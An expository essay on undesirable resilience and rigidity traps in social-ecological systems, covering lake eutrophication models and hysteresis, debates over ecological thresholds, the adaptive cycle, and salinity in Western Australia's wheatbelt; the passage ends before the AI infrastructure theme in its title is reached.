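# Undesirable Resilience and Rigidity Traps: Social-Ecological Theory and AI-Dependent Infrastructure

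## Resilience, and why it can belong to a bad state

In ecology and in the study of how societies use natural resources, resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and keep the same basic structure, function and feedbacks. This definition is neutral, so a polluted lake or a dictatorship can be resilient, even though the word is a compliment in ordinary speech and in most policy documents. Undesirable resilience is the resilience of the parts of a system that keep producing harmful outcomes. Much of the theory comes from ecologists, and some of their best-studied examples are lakes.

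European settlers began ploughing the prairie around Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, in about 1840, and sewage slowly enriched the water over the following century. Shortly after the Second World War, farming intensified, the towns spread, and water quality collapsed. After a decade of public debate, the authorities agreed to divert the sewage from the lake. They finished the work in 1971, but the water improved only slightly. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) explains that this was partly because phosphorus, the nutrient that matters most for algal growth in these lakes, was still arriving, now from fertiliser, larger dairy herds and sprawling suburbs. Mendota is therefore not a clean test of what happens when pollution stops.

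Phosphorus in the sediment explains the rest. When the water is low in phosphorus, oxygen stays plentiful through the summer and iron compounds in the sediment hold on to their phosphorus. When the water is high in phosphorus, algae grow thickly, then die and sink, and their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom. Without oxygen, the iron compounds release their phosphorus, which feeds more algae, so the lake can stay murky for a long time after the pipes close. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, had already observed that lakes recovered only gradually after sewage diversion, and linked the slowness to the nutrients in their sediments. According to Carpenter and colleagues, managers have restored very few lakes that collapsed into the murky condition, and the restored ones often need continuing intervention to stay clear.

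### Regimes, feedbacks and basins

A social-ecological system consists of people, their institutions and the ecosystem they depend on, studied as one linked system. An example is a lake together with the farms, towns and public bodies around it. In *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience*, Walker, Gunderson and colleagues (2006) argue that the social and ecological parts are easy to name but hard to separate, so neither is just an addition to the other.

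A feedback is an effect that acts back on its own cause. Reinforcing (or positive) feedback pushes a change further in the same direction, as the loop of algae, oxygen and phosphorus does. Stabilising (or negative) feedback counteracts the change. A regime is a persistent way in which a system works, maintained by its own feedbacks, whereas a state is the set of values that the system's variables have at one moment. A clear lake may be a little greener in August than in April and still be in the same regime, because the same feedbacks operate in both months. Beyond some threshold the feedbacks themselves change, which is called a regime shift.

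The basin of attraction is the set of conditions from which a system returns to a given regime. Ecologists usually draw it as a hollow in a landscape, with the system as a ball that weather, markets and human decisions push around. A landscape may have several hollows separated by ridges. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways for the ball to end up in a different hollow. A shock can push the ball over a ridge, or the landscape can shift so that the ridge moves past the ball. In a lake, for example, the clear-water hollow shrinks and the murky one widens as phosphorus from decades of fertiliser and manure builds up in the surrounding soil. Returning to the original regime may also require a larger change in conditions than leaving it did, a property that ecologists call hysteresis.

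### Speed of return and room to absorb

Resilience has two quite different meanings. Engineering resilience is the speed with which a system returns to its equilibrium after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance a regime can absorb before it turns into another one. Holling (1973) drew the distinction but called the speed of return "stability" and kept "resilience" for the capacity to absorb change and persist. The present labels date from Holling's *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996).

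Holling's main example was the spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the fir forests of eastern Canada. The budworm had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare in between. An outbreak requires both mature stands of fir and a run of unusually dry years; until then, predators and parasites keep the insect's numbers low. During an outbreak, the budworm kills most of the mature fir, and its own population then collapses. Spruce and birch suffer less and gain ground, but the fir crowds them again between outbreaks. The forest does badly when judged by how quickly it returns to equilibrium, because every population swings wildly. Yet these swings keep all the species in the system, since the fir would shut out its competitors without the budworm. Holling concluded that the forest was highly unstable and that its enormous resilience came from this instability.

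Holling found the opposite case in the fisheries of the Great Lakes. The lakes are fairly uniform and sheltered from extremes of climate, and their fish populations had varied little. Fleets took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for long periods, until the populations dropped suddenly. Fishing pressure then eased, but none of the populations showed signs of returning to its earlier numbers. Holling used this contrast to warn managers that a policy aimed at a steady maximum yield may hold output constant while it shrinks the basin of attraction, so that a rare event the system could once have absorbed now causes sudden collapse.

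The distinction matters just as much for regimes that people want to leave, because speed of return is a poor guide to how hard a regime is to escape. A murky lake may return slowly to its murky state after every disturbance and still sit in a very wide basin. Holling proposed two measures of how hard it is to leave a basin. The area of the basin indicates how large a chance shift the system can take without leaving. The height of the lowest point on the basin's rim, measured from the equilibrium at the bottom, indicates how much the underlying forces would have to change before no path led back to that equilibrium. He conceded that both measures require an immense amount of knowledge, more than ecologists will usually have.

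Later writers added terms but did not quite agree on how they relate to resilience. Carpenter and colleagues treat resistance, the external force needed to displace a system by a given amount, as a complement to resilience. A system with a small basin can outlast one with a large basin if the first is much harder to push. Three years later Walker and colleagues, with Carpenter among them, made resistance one of four aspects of resilience, alongside latitude (the width of the basin), precariousness (how near the system is to the edge) and panarchy (the influence of larger and smaller systems on the one under study). Thorén (2021), in *Resilience*, calls the concept "famously messy" and thinks it has become messier with time. These accounts still share a usable core idea, that a regime is resilient to the extent that it is hard to turn into a different one.

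### Managing a regime and replacing it

The social half of the system differs from the ecological half because people can act on resilience. Walker and colleagues define adaptability as the capacity of the actors in a system to influence its resilience. In a murky lake, this could take two forms. Managers might bind the phosphate chemically, which would move the lake into the clear-water basin without changing the basins themselves. Or farmers might change how they use the land, so that phosphorus in the soil falls, the murky basin shrinks and the clear one expands.

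Transformability is the capacity to create a fundamentally different system when the present one is untenable or unacceptable. The 2004 paper illustrates it with the rangelands of southeastern Zimbabwe. Decades of cattle ranching had degraded the vegetation, and the terms of trade had turned against the ranchers. A severe drought in the early 1980s then triggered a change from many separate ranches to a few wildlife conservancies. The owners removed the livestock and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting. Grass, shrubs and cattle, which had completely described the old system, could not describe the new one. However, the same paper lists Zimbabwe among the places where an autocratic regime at a higher level later pulled a transformed region back.

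The 2004 definition covers only systems that have become untenable. That is too narrow for undesirable resilience, since a bad regime may be tenable, and often that is the problem. People may need to replace it because they find it unacceptable, long before it fails by itself.

In *Resilience thinking*, Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) define these terms a little differently. They treat adaptability as part of resilience, the capacity to adjust while staying on the current course, and transformability as the capacity to cross thresholds into new courses of development. Restoring a murky lake, which would count as adaptation under the earlier paper's definitions, looks more like transformation under these. More importantly, they argue that transforming small systems can support the resilience of the larger system that contains them, and they call for deliberately transforming social-ecological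 systems whose persistence threatens the Earth system as a whole. The same policy can therefore break resilience in one place and preserve it in another.

### Resilience of what, to what

In *From Metaphor to Measurement: Resilience of What to What?*, Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can assess resilience without naming the regime and the disturbances that might end it. For the Wisconsin lakes, they choose the resilience of the clear-water regime to short bursts of phosphorus, such as the runoff from fields after a storm. This resilience depends on how much phosphorus the sediment already holds. At low levels, the lake returns to clear water from any starting point, so the resilience of the clear regime is in effect infinite. At high levels, the lake turns murky from any starting point, and the resilience of the clear regime is zero. At intermediate levels, both regimes are possible,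 and the resilience of clear water is the amount of extra phosphorus the lake can take before it turns murky. Since ecologists can rarely measure this amount in the field, they recommend tracking soil phosphorus instead, which changes slowly and rises as resilience falls.

Changing the "of what" can reverse the verdict on whether the same place is resilient. In the rangelands of western New South Wales, heavy grazing and the end of Aboriginal burning let shrubs replace much of the grass that sheep eat, and wool production proved fragile. But goats browse on shrubs, and when goat meat came to pay as well as wool, some landholders switched. Livestock farming was therefore resilient even though wool production was not. Changing the time span can also reverse the verdict. Iron axes helped early farming societies persist by letting them clear more forest and grow more food, until so little forest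 remained that fallow periods could no longer restore the soil. A region that survives drought on supplies from the rest of the state is resilient only as long as the state can pay for them.

The definition is neutral because it is this specific. Carpenter and colleagues write that resilience "can be desirable or undesirable", unlike sustainability, which is a goal and therefore implies a preference. Their examples of resilient conditions that lower social welfare are polluted water supplies and dictatorships. Walker and colleagues (2006) make the same point with harsh dictatorships and the desertified parts of the Sahel. They add that one section of society may want a regime that another wants gone, which is why later writers also ask "for whom".

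### The rival names

Researchers in different fields noticed independently that bad arrangements can persist, and they gave this persistence different names. Dornelles, Boyd and colleagues (2020) collected ten of these names in *Towards a bridging concept for undesirable resilience in social-ecological systems*. They treat the names as near-synonyms, but the names add different things to the basic idea of persistence.

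Three of these terms add an adjective to "resilience". Perverse resilience involves injustice and power. Its standard example is the Australian coal industry, whose influence on unions and governments has helped keep climate policy ineffective. Unhelpful resilience, a term from ecological restoration, means more narrowly that a disturbed ecosystem will not return to its earlier condition without assistance. Wicked resilience refers to several vicious circles, such as poverty, overexploitation and pollution, that interlock so that no single level of government can undo them.

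Another group of concepts explains persistence by history. Path dependency means that earlier steps in one direction make further steps in that direction more likely, often through increasing returns, where each new investment raises the value of earlier ones. Institutional inertia is the tendency of political institutions to resist change. Lock-in is persistence produced by earlier investments, increasing returns and institutions that developed together.

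The trap terms describe a situation from the standpoint of the people caught in it. Most work on social traps concerns poverty that perpetuates itself because people below a certain level of assets lack the means to rise above it. In a social-ecological trap, environmental damage and social hardship reinforce each other. The rigidity trap, in which a tightly controlled and highly connected system resists the change it needs, also belongs to this family. Maladaptation differs from the other terms because it names an action rather than a lasting condition. It is a measure meant to reduce vulnerability to climate change that instead increases it, for the intended beneficiaries or for someone else.

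### Counting the words

Dornelles and colleagues suspected that the variety of names was keeping researchers apart. They hypothesized that each synonym is confined to its own discipline, and that the synonyms are therefore less evenly spread across fields than "resilience" is. To test this, they searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers from 1970 to 2018 with one of the terms in the title, abstract or keywords. Their main results come from nine research areas in Web of Science, ranging from philosophy and sociology to agriculture. They divided the number of papers using a term in each area by the total number of papers in that area, so that large fields would not dominate the results. They then computed the coefficient of variation of these rates, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A term that every field used at the same rate would score zero,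 and higher scores mean more uneven use.

| Term | Papers, 2000–2018 | Variation across nine research areas | Variation across three broad categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| resilience | 17,505 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| social trap | 845 | 0.85 | above 0.67 |
| path dependency | 1,069 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| lock-in | 1,697 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| perverse resilience | 8 | above 1.03 | 0.43 |

Resilience appears in more papers than all its synonyms together, and the gap has grown. Before 2000, resilience appeared in 830 papers and the synonyms in 490; from 2000 to 2018, the counts were 17,505 and 4,256. The silo hypothesis holds across the nine research areas, where every synonym is spread less evenly than resilience. It fails when those areas are merged into arts and humanities, social sciences, and life sciences, because three synonyms are then spread more evenly than resilience. The most evenly spread, perverse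 resilience, is scored on only eight papers, which is too few to mean much.

Dornelles and colleagues argue from this that "lock-in" should be the shared term. It is the most common synonym, and a further comparison of ten social-science areas found it spread almost as well as "resilience" (scores of 0.58 and 0.53) and better than "undesirable resilience" (1.38). They also think that it captures both the reinforcing and the stabilising feedbacks that hold a system in place, whereas "path dependency" refers only to history and "institutional inertia" only to institutions. They admit that the term carries value judgements, which its users must make explicit, and that it could be stretched to cover too much.

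The numbers support less of this than the paper suggests. The paper describes its method as a citation analysis, but it counted papers that use a word, which doesn't show whether two authors mean the same thing by it or whether either has read the other. In psychology, one of the nine areas, resilience commonly means a person's ability to cope with adversity, so the word's even spread partly reflects its several meanings. Physicists and engineers also use "lock-in" for a measuring instrument, the lock-in amplifier. This probably helps explain why Web of Science as a whole has more than five times as many lock-in papers as the nine areas do, when the ratio for resilience is under two and a half. Uneven use also doesn't prove that a silo is doing harm, because restoration ecologists and political scientists may keep separate words for the separate things they study. In the case of the murky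 lake, "unhelpful resilience" describes the phosphorus-laden mud exactly, while "lock-in" fits the farms, subsidies and drainage uphill, and merging the terms would lose that distinction.

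## How a bad state keeps itself in place

Two regimes are alternative stable states if both can persist under the same outside conditions, so that the system's history determines which one it is in. The standard example is a lake that stays murky after sewage stops flowing into it. *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999) describes polluted lakes with a single equation and sorts them by how they respond to a cut in the phosphorus flowing in. A reversible lake recovers at once, in proportion to the cut. A hysteretic lake recovers only if the cut is extreme and lasts for some time. An irreversible lake does not recover through such cuts alone, however deep they are.

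### One equation for a lake

Economists took up the equation soon afterwards, and Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, rescale it to its shortest form:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of phosphorus in the water and its algae, and dx/dt is the rate at which that amount changes. The term a is the phosphorus that arrives from outside, in sewage or in runoff from fields. The term bx is the phosphorus that is lost because it sinks to the bottom, flows out or passes into other living things. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the sediment. The equation is scaled so that this recycling runs at half its maximum rate when x is 1. The outside input is given as a share of that maximum, so a = 0.05 means 5 per cent of the maximum recycling rate.

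Most of the model's behaviour comes from the shape of the recycling term. In *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, a survey of two decades of work on the model, Gromov and Upmann (2021) explain that sediment stores phosphorus up to a critical level, beyond which release rises rapidly and then levels off. On a graph, recycling is an S-shaped curve and loss is a straight line with slope b. The lake is in equilibrium wherever input plus recycling equals loss, which can happen at three points. When it does, the lowest is the clear state, the highest is the murky state, and the middle one is the threshold between their basins of attraction. Phosphorus that starts just below the threshold falls to the clear level because losses exceed gains, while phosphorus that starts just above it climbs to the murky level because gains exceed losses.

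Three crossings are possible only if b is small enough. The S-curve's slope never exceeds 3√3/8, or about 0.65. If b is larger than that, the loss line is steeper than the curve everywhere and crosses it only once, so the lake is reversible. Lakes are hysteretic if b is between 0.5 and 0.65, and irreversible if b is 0.5 or less. Mäler and colleagues note that estimates of the parameters differ considerably from lake to lake, so the equation alone is not enough to tell which kind a particular lake is.

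### Tipping and recovering

Suppose b is 0.52, just above the irreversible range. With an input of 0.05, the lake has a clear state at x = 0.13, a threshold at 0.58 and a murky state at 1.31. A lake that has always been clear stays at 0.13. If farming slowly intensifies, the clear state rises, reaching 0.31 when the input is 0.074. There it meets the threshold and both vanish, leaving the murky state as the only equilibrium. At an input of 0.08, the lake settles at 1.47, with more than four times the phosphorus it held just before it tipped.

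The authorities now reduce the input in stages. At an input of 0.05, where the lake used to be clear, phosphorus is still 1.31. It falls to 1.16 at an input of 0.03 and to 1.00 at 0.02. By then the authorities have cut the input by three-quarters, but the lake has lost only about a third of its phosphorus. The murky state disappears when the input falls just below 0.020, and phosphorus then drops to about 0.04. The gap between the input at which the lake turns murky (0.074) and the input at which it clears again (0.020) is the lake's hysteresis.

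The size of the gap is very sensitive to b. Mäler and colleagues use b = 0.6, for which the lake tips at 0.1021 and recovers at 0.0898. Recovery then takes a cut of 12 per cent from the tipping point, compared with 73 per cent when b = 0.52. When b is 0.5 or less, the recovery point falls to zero or below, and no cut is enough. With b = 0.48 and no outside input, a murky lake can stay at x = 1.33, where it loses 0.64 units of phosphorus per unit of time and regains the same amount from the sediment. Managers would have to change b, for example by introducing fish that alter the food web, or push the phosphorus below the threshold by some other means.

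A bad state can therefore outlast its original cause, so its persistence is poor evidence that the cause is still at work. A policy that removes the cause may be necessary and still produce no visible improvement.

Cutting phosphorus input may make a murky lake easier to restore even if the water looks no clearer. When the input falls from 0.05 to 0.03, phosphorus in the lake falls by only 11 per cent, so anyone judging by the water's appearance would call the policy a failure. But the murky state is now 0.41 above the threshold, down from 0.73. An intervention that would have failed before the cut, such as a single treatment to bind phosphorus, could now succeed.

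### Width and speed

The model gives the clear and the murky state the same kind of resilience and lets us measure both in the same units. Carpenter (2002), in *Ecological Futures*, measures resilience as the distance from a stable equilibrium to the edge of its basin. Another possible measure is how far the input must change before the state ceases to exist. Engineering resilience, or speed of return, is a third. For b = 0.52, the equation gives these values:

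| | Clear, input 0.05 | Murky, input 0.05 | Clear, input 0.03 | Murky, input 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus level (x) | 0.13 | 1.31 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| Distance to the threshold | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Change in input that ends the state | +0.024 | −0.030 | +0.044 | −0.010 |
| Rate of return after a small disturbance | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

At an input of 0.05, the clear lake looks more resilient by speed of recovery, but the murky lake is more resilient by distance to the threshold. After a small disturbance, the clear lake makes up about 24 per cent of the remaining distance to its equilibrium in each unit of time, and the murky lake about 15 per cent. A storm that adds 0.5 units of phosphorus takes the clear lake to 0.63, past the threshold, and the lake then turns murky by itself. A treatment that removes 0.5 units from the murky lake takes it to 0.81, and it drifts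 back to where it was. The two measures give different results because speed depends on the forces close to the equilibrium, while distance depends on where the basin ends.

The speed of return is more useful for following one state over time. As the input falls from 0.05 to 0.03 and the murky state nears the point where it disappears, its rate of return drops from 0.17 to 0.10. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and look for it as a warning that a regime is about to shift. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review from 2026, describes an experiment in which Carpenter and his co-workers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake. As the lake approached its shift, its measurements fluctuated more widely and each one resembled the previous one more closely, as the theory predicts. In principle, reformers could use the same signs to detect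 that a bad regime is weakening.

As a measure, distance also ignores how likely each disturbance is. One heavy storm can wash a large amount of phosphorus into a lake, but no common event takes a comparable amount out. Even if the two basins were equally wide, the murky state would probably last longer, because most disturbances push the lake towards it.

### What would count as proof

This explanation assumes that real lakes have two alternative stable states. A regime can persist for other reasons, and ecologists disagree about how often alternative stable states occur in nature. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes*, a study of Lake Sanabria in Spain, lists the evidence an observer would need: an abrupt shift, a reinforcing feedback behind it, only a gradual change in outside conditions, measurements that cluster around two values, and hysteresis. Sanabria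 met some of these conditions, but a proper test of hysteresis would have required a longer record in which the lake shifted back and forth several times. Carpenter (2002) also thinks that multiple states are difficult to demonstrate, because shifts are rare and have several causes. In his view, the best-documented cases combine experiments, long observation, comparisons between lakes and fitted models.

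The feedbacks are well established. The loop of oxygen and iron operates mainly in lakes deep enough for the water to form layers in summer. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes a second loop, in shallow lakes, that runs through light, plants and fish. In murky water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Waves and feeding fish then stir up the bare sediment, and the tiny animals that graze on algae have no plants to hide among, so fish eat most of them. In clear water, plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients and shelter the grazers. Researchers disagree about whether these loops can hold a lake in one state for decades or only delay its response.

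A single case rarely shows whether a lake is in a second stable state or is just recovering slowly. In 1973, a new treatment plant at Shagawa Lake in Minnesota cut the phosphorus entering the lake by 80 per cent. According to the Resilience Alliance, a network of researchers, the water still lacked oxygen in 1981 because the sediment was releasing phosphorus. Recycling can therefore offset a very large cut for eight years, but the lake's condition in 1981 fits either explanation.

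Removing fish is also an ambiguous test. Strange (2007), in *Facing the Brink without Crossing It*, reports that Dutch managers often net about 80 per cent of the fish in a murky lake after reducing its nutrients, a one-time measure that Scheffer calls "shock therapy". Some of these lakes were still clear a decade later, as one would expect if the netting had pushed them into another basin. But the nutrient reduction might have cleared the water on its own. Where managers remove fish without reducing nutrients, the water usually turns murky again within five to ten years. The model predicts this too if the input is above 0.074, where no clear state exists.

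### Looking for thresholds in thousands of experiments

Large samples avoid some of these problems. Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, assembled 4,601 measured responses of ecosystems to pressures such as fertiliser, warming, fishing and changes in land use. The measurements came from 36 datasets, each combining many studies of the same kind of pressure. If ecosystems commonly have thresholds, the responses in a dataset should vary much more at the level of pressure where some systems begin to tip, and they may split into two groups.

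The first test checked only whether the response changed as the pressure rose, and it did in 23 of the 36 datasets. The variability of the responses changed significantly in eight. Of these eight, three showed an increase only at the highest pressures and two showed a decrease, which left three that fitted a threshold. None of the 36 showed two separate groups of responses. Hillebrand and colleagues conclude that ecosystems mostly respond gradually, with a great deal of scatter, and that policymakers should give up the general expectation of finding safe limits in the data.

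Defenders of thresholds answered that pooled data cannot overturn the evidence from individual ecosystems. In the lake equation, a lake with b = 0.52 tips at an input of 0.074 and a lake with b = 0.6 tips at 0.102, so data pooled from many lakes with different values of b would show a smooth rise even if every lake jumped. Hillebrand and colleagues had run simulations that support this point. When they built thresholds into artificial data and added moderate noise, the test for two groups no longer detected them. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out thresholds, but argue that a threshold nobody can detect is of little use for setting limits. The defenders disagree, because people who know that a threshold may exist tend to keep away from it, as fishers in Colombia did in a behavioural experiment.

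The results have a more basic limitation for the study of undesirable resilience. Hillebrand and colleagues selected studies in which a pressure had acted on an ecosystem and left out studies of efforts to relieve one, so their evidence is mostly about how ecosystems degrade, while hysteresis concerns how they recover. An ecosystem that degrades smoothly could still be slow or costly to restore.

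### Nine hundred shallow lakes

The more direct challenge comes from lake data. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) compared nutrients in the water with chlorophyll, a green pigment that indicates how much algae a lake contains. It used 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes, 780 in Denmark and 122 in the north-eastern United States, all with a mean depth of less than three metres.

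The team averaged each lake's data over several years because the weather or a change in fish numbers can make any lake unusually clear or green in a single summer, so one year's data fit either theory. Averaging removes much of this noise. If lakes have two states, the averages should separate into two groups, and a single straight line should fit them no better than it fits the yearly data. If lakes respond gradually, the line should fit better as more years are averaged. The team confirmed with simulated lakes that the method could tell the two situations apart.

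The real lakes behaved like the simulated lakes without alternative states. For the 99 lakes with enough data to calculate five-year averages, phosphorus explained 70 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll in single years and 83 per cent in the averages. The data showed no second group of lakes. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the theory "does not stand the test of time". They also cite an earlier review, which found that very few of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh waters met strict criteria.

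This is strong evidence against the idea that shallow lakes in general are either clear or murky with nothing in between. It is weaker evidence against the model in this section, which gives a lake two possible states only within a limited range of inputs. Lakes with very little or very much phosphorus should lie on a single line even if the model is right. The team repeated the analysis for a middle range of nutrients and found broadly the same pattern, but only 27 lakes had five-year averages in that range, and the fits were poorer.

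The other reason is that Davidson and colleagues related algae to the phosphorus already in the water, whereas the hysteresis in the equation is between the phosphorus entering a lake and the phosphorus in its water. At an input of 0.05, one lake can hold 0.13 units and another 1.31. If algae simply increase with the phosphorus in the water, both lakes fall on the same straight line, one near the bottom and the other near the top. The study therefore tests the loop of light, plants and fish much more directly than it tests recycling from the sediment. It still provides some evidence against recycling, which also implies that chlorophyll should cluster around two levels, because the researchers found only one cluster. However, differences between lakes could have blurred two clusters into one, so a decisive test would have to track individual lakes as their phosphorus inflow rises and falls.

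The study has not ended the dispute. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, published three years later, still treats shallow lakes as the standard case of a tipping system. The two views differ less in practice than the dispute suggests, because under both, managers need to reduce nutrients. Daniel Graeber, one of Davidson's co-authors, says in *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023) that adding predatory fish cannot stabilise a shallow lake in the long run and that only a consistent reduction in nutrients will. The views differ on the effect of a partial cut, which should bring a partial improvement on Graeber's account but may bring almost none under the older theory.

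### Slow stores and costly exits

Even if true alternative states are rare, bad states can last a long time. Davidson and colleagues cite delays of 10 to 15 years before fish and plants respond to a change in nutrients, and name phosphorus left in the sediment as another possible cause of delay. The soil around a lake can delay recovery for longer. Gromov and Upmann describe Carpenter's version of the lake model, which tracks phosphorus in soil, water and sediment separately. Each year, the soil loses a fixed fraction of its phosphorus to runoff. If that fraction were 1 per cent and farmers added no more phosphorus than their crops removed, the soil would take about 69 years to lose half its store. This part of the model has no threshold or second basin. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, Carpenter describes this kind of pollution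 as irreversible without substantial changes in how people manage soil.

The three-part model also changes what it means to call a lake irreversible. The single equation treats the sediment as a store of phosphorus that never runs out, so a lake can stay murky forever even with no outside input. In the three-part model, phosphorus leaves for good when it flows out of the lake or when new mud buries it, and without outside input these losses would eventually empty both the water and the sediment. An irreversible lake is then one whose stored phosphorus keeps it murky for longer than anyone is prepared to wait, though the difference may hardly matter to the people who live beside it.

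Even the single equation can produce long delays. With b = 0.52, an input of 0.019 is just low enough to eliminate the stable murky state, but a lake that starts at x = 1.00 still takes more than 150 units of time to become clear. At an input of 0.05, by comparison, the lake recovers from most of a small disturbance in four to six units. The delay arises because losses barely exceed gains around x = 0.96, so x almost stops changing. To observers who watched for only 50 units, the murky lake would appear stable, even though no stable murky state exists at that input.

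Gradual change is also hard to notice. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a press release on the threshold study, Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up. Their idea of a healthy ecosystem shifts along with the ecosystem. After a few decades, people may no longer see a degraded lake as degraded, and the demand to restore it fades.

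A bad state can also last because leaving it is expensive, even where the ecosystem could recover quickly. Such switching costs help explain why American policy on farm runoff has achieved so little. Carpenter (2002) writes that economic analyses frequently find that controlling diffuse pollution would leave society better off. But the sources are many and scattered, and control often means intervening on private land, so the United States had not adopted effective policies despite understanding the problem well.

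Switching costs and hysteresis can reinforce each other. Mäler and colleagues imagine two communities that share a lake with b = 0.6. Discharging phosphorus lets each community's farms grow, but both communities suffer when the water deteriorates. If they cooperate, they choose a total input of 0.1 and the lake stays clear. If each considers only its own interest, there are two possible outcomes in which neither can gain by changing its discharge alone. In one, they discharge a total of 0.1012 and the lake stays clear, just below its tipping point of 0.1021. In the other, they discharge 0.2108, the lake is murky, and both communities are much worse off.

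Suppose they finally agree to cooperate when the lake is already murky. Returning to the ideal input of 0.1 would not help, because the lake turns clear only below 0.0898. They must first cut their discharges by more than half, to below the level they can return to once the lake is clear, and bear that cost while the water is still murky. *Resilience and restoration of lakes* (1997) argues more broadly that when a lake degrades, new mechanisms of resilience replace the wetlands, forests and food webs that once kept the water clear, and that these mechanisms tie the lake to the economy and society of the surrounding region.

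## The rigidity trap in theory and models

The lake model explains persistence by how phosphorus behaves in water and mud, and it includes people mainly as the source of the phosphorus. In a rigidity trap, the system persists because people have organised themselves with connections so dense and control so tight that they block the change it needs. Gunderson and Holling set out the idea in *Panarchy* (2002), which they edited, as a departure from a more general scheme they call the adaptive cycle.

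### The adaptive cycle

Ecologists developed the cycle from case studies of ecosystems and often illustrate it with the budworm forest of eastern Canada. It has four phases. During growth, young trees compete for light on open ground, and the fastest growers do best. During conservation, mature fir dominates, growth slows, and the stand ties up most of the available resources. Release begins when a budworm outbreak kills the fir, quickly undoing decades of accumulation. During reorganisation, seedlings and the surviving spruce and birch start a new forest, which may differ from the old one. Growth and conservation form the front loop, which is slow and fairly predictable, while release and reorganisation form the back loop, which is fast and hard to predict.

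*Formalizing the Panarchy Adaptive Cycle with the Cusp Catastrophe* (Zwick and Hughes, 2017) defines three properties that rise and fall over the cycle. Potential is the capital a system has built up, such as the biomass of a forest or the assets of an economy. Connectedness is the reach and strength of the system's internal links, and therefore the degree to which its own parts, rather than outside factors, determine what happens in it. Resilience keeps its usual meaning. In the conservation phase, potential peaks and links multiply until the system is over-connected, while resilience falls. Eventually a disturbance triggers the release phase.

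The social version of the cycle owes much to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that new technologies first open up growth and later give way in a burst of "creative destruction". *Resilience, Adaptive Capacity, and the "Lock-in Trap" of the Western Australian Agricultural Region* (Allison and Hobbs, 2004) summarises his account as one in which market forces govern the innovation phase, while monopolies, institutional hierarchies and social rigidity govern the consolidation phase. On this view every mature economy becomes somewhat rigid, so a trap must involve more than this ordinary rigidity.

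### Traps outside the cycle

If each property can be low or high, there are eight possible combinations. The cycle uses four. *Panarchy* names two others as traps, and Allison and Hobbs added a third.

| Phase or trap | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | low | low | high |
| Conservation | high | high | low |
| Release | low | high | low |
| Reorganisation | high | low | high |
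| Poverty trap | low | low | low |
| Rigidity trap | high | high | high |
| Lock-in trap | low | high | high |
| (no name) | high | low | low |

A system in a rigidity trap has the wealth and dense connections of the conservation phase but has kept its resilience, so the release that would normally follow does not come. The example in *Panarchy* is industrial agriculture, where command-and-control management has squeezed out diversity, and power, politics and profit reinforce one another. *Navigating the adaptive cycle* (Fath, Dean and Katzmair, 2015) describes a rigid organisation as a network in which a few members hold most of the influence, and there is little variety among the members or in the routes by which information and resources travel. The organisation has refined its processes so far that it has no room for anything new.

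A poverty trap is the opposite case, with connections and resources too weak to organise change. Fath and colleagues place it at the entrance to the growth phase, where a system cannot get the resources and information it needs to start growing. Its low score for resilience makes sense only if it refers to livelihoods, which a bad harvest can ruin, because the poverty itself is very persistent and therefore resilient in the sense used so far. The three scores therefore mean little unless it is clear what is being scored.

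They also leave out much of what makes real traps persist. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Insight #5 Social-ecological traps* (2016) notes that researchers have described poverty and rigidity traps mainly as social phenomena, separate from the ecosystems that shape them and that they affect. *Traps and sustainable development in rural areas* (Haider, Boonstra and colleagues, 2017) reviews work on rural poverty and concludes that minimal definitions of a trap cannot explain how one arises. It calls for a definition that also covers influences between larger and smaller scales, path dependence, outside drivers, and the diversity of the people and ecosystems involved.

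### Wheat and salt in Western Australia

Allison and Hobbs use "lock-in trap" for one particular set of scores, so the term is narrower than "lock-in". It comes from the agricultural region of Western Australia, where ecosystems and outside drivers matter a great deal. The region covers about 14 million hectares, most of it used for wheat and sheep. Farmers had cleared half of it by the late 1920s and about 90 per cent by the end of the 1960s. Native perennial plants had kept the groundwater low. Without them the water table rose, carrying salt towards the surface, and by 2000 salinity affected 16 per cent of the region. That share is forecast to reach 33 per cent eventually. The groundwater may settle between 2030 and 2050 in parts of the west, but in the east it could take 300 years.

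Salinity was foreseeable. A royal commission on the region's mallee country, a dry shrubland, discounted it as a concern in 1918, although salt was already visible in the soil. The government released land that its scientific advisers considered unsuitable, and nobody took the effects of clearing seriously until the 1990s.

Allison and Hobbs followed five variables through the twentieth century: the area of productive land, the number of farms, the age of farmers, wheat yields, and the terms of trade (the prices farmers receive relative to the prices they pay). Yields rose because new varieties and better agronomy more than made up for the wheat lost to salt. Almost everything else deteriorated. The number of farms fell from about 23,000 in 1968 to about 9,000 in 2000, and the average age of farmers rose from 48 to 52 during the 1990s alone. Because the terms of trade declined, farmers had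 to produce more each year to earn the same income.

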